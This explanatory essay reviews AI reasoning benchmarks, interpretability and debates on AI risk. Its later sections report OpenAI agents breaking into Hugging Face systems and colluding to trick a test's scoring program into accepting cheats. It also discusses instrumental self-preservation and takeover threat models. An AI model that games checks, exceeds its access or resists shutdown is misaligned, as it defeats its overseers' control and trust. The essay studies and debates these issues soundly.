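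Solving one puzzle doesn't show that a program has the concept behind it. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, therefore wrote ten easy puzzles for each of 16 concepts, with three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 test grids. In one puzzle about "sameness", the solver must keep only the objects that share a shape, and in another, only the lines that point the same way. People solved 91% of the test grids. The winner of a 2020 ARC competition, which searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations, solved 52%, and GPT-4 solved 25%.

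Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, examined two possible explanations for GPT-4's poor results. The first was the prompt, and better instructions and a worked example raised the model's score to 33%. The second was the format, because some people had argued that it was unfair to give the model numbers when people saw pictures. On the 48 simplest test grids, GPT-4V, which can see pictures, scored 23–25%, compared with 65–69% for the text version and 95% for people.

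In the final episode, released on 4 December 2024, Mitchell said that no machine came anywhere near people on ARC and that nobody had won its $600,000 prize. The prize was unclaimed because it required a score above 85% on a hidden set of 100 puzzles, and the best entry that year got about 54%. But the comparison with people was already doubtful, because people in one large study averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

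Later that month, Chollet and colleagues reported that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 76% on another set of 100 puzzles, and 88% when it used more computation. The model wasn't eligible for the prize, but Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". He and his colleagues released a much harder version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. Reasoning models have since outscored people on the original ARC, and AI companies now report ARC scores when they release new models.

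Mitchell's group then used ConceptARC again to test o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues also asked each model to state its rule and compared the models' rules with those people had given in the 2023 study.

| Solver | Format | Guesses allowed | Test grids solved | Source |
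|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Pictures | 3 | 91% | Moskvichev and colleagues |
| GPT-4, detailed instructions | Numbers | 3 | 33% | Mitchell and colleagues |
| People | Pictures | 1 | 73% | Beger and colleagues |
| o3 | Numbers | 1 | 77% | Beger and colleagues |
| o3 | Pictures | 1 | 6% | Beger and colleagues |
| o3 with Python | Pictures | 1 | 29% | Beger and colleagues |

When the grids were given as numbers, o3 did slightly better than people, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

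With pictures, the scores instead understated the models' ability. o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of the test grids but solved only 29%, and Gemini gave it for 24% but solved only 6%. The models often found the intended rule but failed to produce the correct grid, sometimes because they misjudged its size. Cartmill's warning applies here, since someone who looked only at the scores would have missed this ability.

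The comparison of rules has some weaknesses. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers, and the 2023 study hadn't collected rules for wrong answers. People also saw colours rather than numbers, so they couldn't use Gemini's shortcut. Still, the result supports Pavlick's point about exams, because two solvers can get the same score in different ways.

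### Getting it right every time

A model can get one answer right with only part of the rule, so it helps to test the same rule many times. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

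The 23% is better than it sounds, because the model would have gotten all ten grids right in only about 1% of the puzzles if its correct answers had been spread at random. Its correct answers were concentrated in certain puzzles. It may have fully worked out some rules and only partly worked out others, and some puzzles may also be easier. The researchers trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles. With three examples of each rule, it got all ten grids right in 2% of the puzzles, and with 24 examples, in 58%. This fits Mitchell's remark that machine learning is built to find patterns in many examples, not in one to three.

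Pavlick's warning about scores has held up best. Mitchell's claim about ARC was out of date within weeks. Her wider claim, that machines couldn't generalize broadly from a few examples, no longer holds for text puzzles, though it still fairly described how models handled pictures in 2025. Ullman's lookup table can't explain o3's success on new puzzles, but his method of changing the details still reveals real weaknesses.

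When a model produces new mathematics, it is even harder to argue that it is only recalling stored answers. Strogatz asked Mitchell about the unit distance problem, a question from the mathematician Paul Erdős that an AI model had recently solved by combining two areas of mathematics. She called this creative, but wanted to know how many wrong paths the model had tried and how it identified the right one. She compared it with a much older program, which she thought was called EURISKO, that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred and left a person to pick out the few good ones.

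### Looking inside the model

Pavlick puts her hopes in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations by which a neural network produces its output. People wrote the program that trains an LLM, but nobody chose the billions of numbers that training produces. She compares this to planning the route of a parade and later trying to explain why a particular cup is lying on the ground.

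The difficulty is finding the right level of description. Once you know that billiard balls exist, you can explain why one moves when another hits it without using quantum mechanics, even though both are made of particles. In an LLM, the lowest level consists of many matrix multiplications, and at that level its behaviour can look random. For example, a model may change its answer because someone put a space before a full stop. Pavlick hopes to find higher-level components, like the balls, that would explain this behaviour, but she accepts that there may not be any. If there are, researchers could ask whether people use similar ones, which they can't do by comparing matrix multiplications with brain cells.

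One of Pavlick's main tools is path patching, which measures how much each part of a network contributes to the choice of one word over another. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that lead to different next words, copies the internal values of one part from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves towards the first prompt's word. Pavlick compares the method to fMRI because it shows which parts matter. It's better than fMRI in one way, because it changes something inside the network and measures the effect.

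Mondorf and colleagues may have found something like Pavlick's balls. Inside Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar patterns of activity, even when their rules were quite different. Puzzles that shared an operation had more similar patterns than puzzles that didn't in 73% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. But they haven't shown that the model uses these patterns to find its answers. To do that, they would have to change the patterns and see whether the answers change too.

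In 2024, Pavlick wished everyone could wait a decade before deciding whether LLMs are intelligent. In the Quanta Magazine interview Strogatz recorded in July 2026, Mitchell said interpretability was still a fairly small field and she didn't think anybody had worked out the right way to do it. She hopes that within five years interpretability will show what models can and can't do, and what kinds of mistakes they are likely to make.

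### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell thinks researchers could already learn much more from better experiments. She likes the story of Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was reading tiny signals that people unknowingly gave when he reached the right number.

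In the interview with Quanta Magazine, she gave six principles for testing what AI systems can do, which Mitchell also published in *AI Magazine* in 2026:

1. Watch out for your own tendency to see human qualities in anything that speaks fluent English.
2. Be sceptical of hypotheses, including your own, and run control experiments.
3. Make new variations of the test questions to see whether the ability is robust and general.
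4. Probe the system to find out why it gets the results it does, and don't treat it as a black box.
5. Separate performance from competence. A student who has memorized a solution can perform without being competent, and one who freezes in an exam can be competent without performing.
6. Study the failures, and don't hide negative results in a drawer.

Psychologists would find most of this familiar. Mitchell, a computer scientist, says she never had to take a course in experimental methods and that her department never offered one. She adds that AI researchers rarely repeat one another's experiments.

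The principles also take a lot of work to follow. Beger and colleagues had to judge the models' rules by hand because they know of no automatic way to do it. When four of them independently classified the same 192 rules, any two agreed about 85% of the time. Their paper will appear at the NeurIPS conference in 2026, but the newest models in it are from 2025.

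## What the speakers said about the risks of AI

### The AI that fixes global warming

In the third episode of the Santa Fe Institute's season, Mitchell described a fear that some AI researchers take seriously. An AI system told to fix global warming might decide that humans are the problem and that killing them all is the most efficient solution, with nothing in its instructions to rule this out. The story illustrates the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Mitchell asked Ullman and Shanahan whether such fears were realistic, and Phoboo asked her the same question in the final episode.

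The story is older than the podcast. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, a *New York Times* article, quoted a version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his version, a climate control system has to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Russell's system is a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds people in every kind of thinking, and Mitchell's answer depends on this detail. On the podcast, her argument went roughly like this:

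1. A superintelligent AI would be better than people at everything, including understanding people.
2. It would therefore know that the people who asked it to fix global warming wouldn't accept a solution that killed them.
3. A system that intelligent wouldn't try to solve a problem for people in a way it knew they would reject.
4. So the scenario is doubtful, and resources should go to the known harms of AI.

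She phrased much of this as questions, and in the final episode of the Santa Fe Institute's podcast season she conceded that the scenario was possible and that everyone was speculating. She also doubted that anybody would give a machine all the world's resources and tell it to do whatever it liked. People who worry about the scenario usually tell her that the machine doesn't care what we want and will only try to maximize its reward. She doesn't think intelligence works that way, or could.

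### Knowing what people want and wanting it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) had already given the best answer to the third step. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A system needs this skill to work out what people want, but the skill doesn't determine the system's own goals. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence could understand people perfectly and still have calculating the digits of pi as its only goal.

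Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. You can know that a stranger would like your coat and still keep it on. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate action by themselves, a system might have another desire strong enough to override them. It might also be superb at planning but lack whatever lets people grasp moral truths.

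Bostrom then explains how a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous. Almost any goal would give a system reasons to survive, keep that goal and gather resources, which he calls instrumental convergence. A machine that calculates pi could always use more computers, and people are a possible threat to it and a source of raw material. It would cooperate with people as long as that got it more digits, but if it came to expect more digits without them, Bostrom writes, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Understanding people well would make such a machine more dangerous, because it could predict what they would try to stop.

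Bostrom can therefore accept Mitchell's first two steps and dispute only the third. That step goes from "it knows we would object" to "it wouldn't do it", which follows only if a system that understands people also cares what they want. Humans often understand others without caring what they want, as when a good con artist understands his victims well and robs them anyway.

Mitchell has defended her claim at more length in print. In 2019 she argued that human intelligence is hard to separate from emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that a generally intelligent machine would also need common sense, values and social judgment, which would restrain it. In her December 2022 essay for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she disputes the orthogonality thesis. She writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into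 which people insert goals. She thinks a generally intelligent system would more likely develop its goals as we do, through a social and cultural upbringing. Gopnik has discussed a similar idea as a way to train AI. As the hosts describe it, developers would try to program in some humanlike motivations, and training would be more like a childhood with caregivers.

This is a serious objection to the picture of a brilliant machine that takes an order literally, but a weaker reason to feel safe. Psychologists and neuroscientists study minds that evolved, and caregivers bring up children who already want company and approval. Bostrom points out that an artificial mind need not care about anything evolved creatures care about. And if nobody can simply insert a goal into a machine, its makers can't simply insert a good one. Mitchell believes that general intelligence needs humanlike emotions and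 biases, but she says she can't prove it.

Bostrom's thesis also has a limit, which he states in a footnote. It covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, but not how hard they would be to build. In 2012 he thought a superintelligence that only calculates pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. LLMs, however, first learn to imitate human writing. Bostrom allowed that a mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. A model that learns from human writing may also pick up some of them or, if Shanahan is right about role play, may only play characters who have them. The global-warming scenario is therefore logically possible, but its likelihood depends on what training produces.

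Mitchell needs more than doubt about such a disaster to justify the last step of her argument. As she reports in her 2019 article, Bostrom and Russell argue that even a small chance of it is worth preparing for now. Russell adds that the right time to start depends partly on how long it takes to find a solution. Mitchell answers that researchers can't define the problem until they have a better theory of intelligence. In 2019 she also thought there was plenty of time, since generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". That forecast now looks much less likely to be right. In her July 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, she said she never would have dreamed that training on human language and images could get AI to where it is.

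### Ullman's tractor and Shanahan's swindler

Ullman told the hosts he was "reasonably worried", but joked that everyone thinks their own worry is reasonable, just as every driver thinks that anyone slower is a grandma and anyone faster belongs in jail. His main worry doesn't require a machine with goals or beliefs, since a runaway tractor has neither and can still do a lot of harm. Mitchell gave a real example, the stock market "flash crash", which happened because trading programs did things nobody intended.

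Ullman found it more far-fetched that AI systems might someday be agents with their own goals and beliefs. If they were, he said, their goals might not quite match ours, and they might get around what we want even if they understood it. This is close to Bostrom's point, and it contradicts the third step of Mitchell's argument. Ullman couldn't say how near such systems were, but in 2024 he was less worried about them.

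Shanahan worried more that people might use the technology to undermine democracy, commit cybercrime on a large scale, or persuade others to act against their own interests. He was also distressed that generative AI could take away the livelihoods of people in creative industries, though he thinks it could be a sophisticated tool for them too. Mitchell objects on moral grounds that companies trained AI art systems mostly without getting the artists' permission or paying them.

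In Shanahan's view, a model that is only playing a role can still do harm, because a role-played swindle still costs the victim money. His reasoning also applies to a model that plays a rebellious AI, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did in 2023. The Bing chatbot could only talk, but an agent with access to other computers could do real damage while playing the same part, whether or not it wanted anything.

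None of the three people who answered the question made the full case for catastrophic risk. The full case is that AI more capable than people may come soon, that its goals may differ from ours, that it could overpower us, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this. Mitchell described parts of the case to dispute them, and Ullman mentioned one step. Shanahan had written a book, *The Technological Singularity*, but when Mitchell brought it up he joked that it had been a mistake, and he called making predictions "a fool's game". Listeners to these two episodes therefore heard the case mainly as the story about global warming, which is one of the easier versions to doubt.

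### The harms Mitchell puts first

When Phoboo asked about the real risks, Mitchell gave many examples. AI can clone the voice of someone you know, and criminals have used this in scams. People spread disinformation with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings. They also use AI to create fake nude images from photographs of clothed women. "Slop", the mass of AI-generated content that now fills the internet, can be completely untrue, and Google's search engine sometimes returns it as the answer to a question.

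Mitchell has had to deal with slop herself. Somebody used AI to produce a book with the same title as her *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* and listed it on Amazon. She complained, but Amazon deleted the book only after a reporter from *Wired* interviewed her about it.

She also cited an article that the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote near the end of his life about the risks of "artificial people". Dennett worried about AI that passes for human, because people who believe in it will trust it and give it a kind of agency that Mitchell thinks it doesn't and shouldn't have. When Phoboo asked whether there was any way to maintain the quality of information with AI involved, Mitchell said, "I fear not."

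Mitchell also fears that much of science will lose human understanding in favour of prediction, as has happened with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins. AlphaFold works extremely well, but nobody can turn its results into a theory of why proteins fold as they do. She told Quanta Magazine that she once asked a conference panel whether AI would contribute to human understanding of the world, and the panellists asked why they should care about that.

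The public lectures deal with some of the same worries. Complexity Explorer's summary of Mitchell's talk, which matches that of her 2019 lecture, begins with two slogans, AI as "the new electricity" and AI as "our biggest existential threat". It then raises the question of whether we should welcome intelligent machines or fear them, or whether they may not be intelligent at all. Mitchell comes closest to the last view in her *New York Times* article of the same month, where she wrote that the best machines were far below people in all but fairly narrow domains, such as chess or Go. That was a fair reason in 2019 to doubt that superintelligence was close, and also to be careful about using AI "in all aspects of our society", the ethical issue that the summary mentions.

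Eliassi-Rad's 2024 lecture was about people who trust AI too much. According to the Santa Fe Institute's abstract, tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini have no expertise in any field, produce falsehoods and are vulnerable to attacks, yet people often treat them as experts. The tools also feel familiar, so people exaggerate their relationship with them. Eliassi-Rad thinks this increases "epistemic instability", which roughly means that people have weaker grounds for their beliefs. She thinks weak oversight and accountability make the problem worse. Part of her solution is a public that knows more about digital technology.

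Her claim that the tools have no expertise is out of date, now that an AI model has solved a problem posed by Erdős. But her worry about misplaced trust may have become more pressing, because it is harder to know when to doubt a tool that is often right about difficult things. A better-informed public would help with invented references, which anyone can look up, but much less with a good voice clone or an agent working out of public view.

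### The California veto

Mitchell illustrated the choice between speculative and known risks with a California bill, SB 1047. She said on the podcast that the idea of an existential threat to humanity had strongly influenced the bill, and that the governor vetoed it partly because he found its assumptions too speculative. Both statements need some correction.

Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reports that the bill sought to prevent people from using models above a certain level of computing power to cause "critical harms", including cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction. Fear of human extinction may have motivated some of the bill's supporters, but people could cause harms like these with a model that has no goals of its own. Shanahan also listed cybercrime among his concerns.

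In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill selecting models by size and cost. He thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. The bill would also apply strict standards to a large model even when people used it for the most basic functions.

Mitchell's account matches part of Newsom's veto message. Newsom wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", criticized this bill for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and noted that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. But he didn't call the bill's assumptions speculative. He agreed with its author that California can't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there is no problem to solve, so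 his veto is weak support for putting catastrophic risks second.

### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Mitchell argues that how people regulate AI depends on how they picture it. If they see AI as a new tool, they may regulate its uses, as they do with medical devices or car designs. If they see it as an agent that may go "rogue", they will want something more aggressive, such as limits on the computing power for training models. She is sympathetic to the first picture, which Gopnik shares, and writes that an LLM has no self-generated desires or motivations. In the Quanta Magazine interview a month later, she said the polarized reaction to AI had surprised her a little, but she didn't take a side on catastrophic risk.

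In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI first said the agents had done this on their own to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated. Their August report, summarized in Greenblatt's (2026) *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes agents working together for days to trick the test's scoring program into accepting cheats. METR concluded that the agents apparently broke in to learn how the scoring worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The motive remains somewhat uncertain because METR had to reconstruct it and found that 7% of the transcripts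 it examined were spoofed.

One reading is that training can produce systems that pursue scores against their makers' wishes. Mitchell's 2022 essay describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba vacuum to stop bumping into furniture, so he set up a neural network that rewarded speed and penalized collisions of the front bumper. The Roomba then always drove backwards. The OpenAI agents knew far more about people than the Roomba, which understood nothing about its owner, but they still pursued the score. They also tried to pass off cheats as solutions, which suggests that they could tell the two apart. Their behaviour looks like what Mitchell's opponents had told her to expect from a machine that maximizes its reward.

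On another reading, these agents aren't evidence against Mitchell's argument, which concerns an AI that exceeds people at everything, including understanding people. The agents were taking a test about hacking, and they may not have grasped how much their makers would mind a real break-in. If so, like Ullman's tractor, they did harm because they understood too little. Mitchell has long wanted AI to understand more, and in a lecture excerpted in the National Academies' *Just How Intelligent Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), one of her two biggest questions was how AI can learn to understand our values and intentions better, so that it becomes safer and more trustworthy.

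Mitchell's argument holds on the second reading, but it then offers no reassurance about any system short of full superintelligence. Her advice to concentrate on known risks, such as deepfakes and slop, should now also cover agents that act against their makers' wishes. Anthropic has reported similar incidents, and The Decoder says that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

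METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, to find out how training and deployment produced the motives behind them. This could also help test the third step of Mitchell's argument. Evidence that models respect people's wishes more as they understand people better would support her, while evidence that they only get better at working around those wishes would support Bostrom.

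Nobody has shown that such incidents could grow into a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would first have to become much better at carrying out long plans by itself, avoiding detection and oversight, getting into important real-world systems, and preventing shutdown.

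Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals run things on Earth as humans do today, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He puts the risk for the coming year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He and Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who organized the lectures, both warned about the alignment problem and said that the time to solve it is running out fast (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

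Christiano's figures are one expert's judgement, and in the summer's incidents agents acted against their makers' wishes but didn't show that they could take over. But his warning doesn't have the weakness Mitchell found in the global-warming story, because it doesn't depend on anyone giving a machine a careless order and the world's resources. To answer him, a sceptic would have to argue that systems too capable to stop are more than three years away, or that developers will learn to control what their systems pursue before then.
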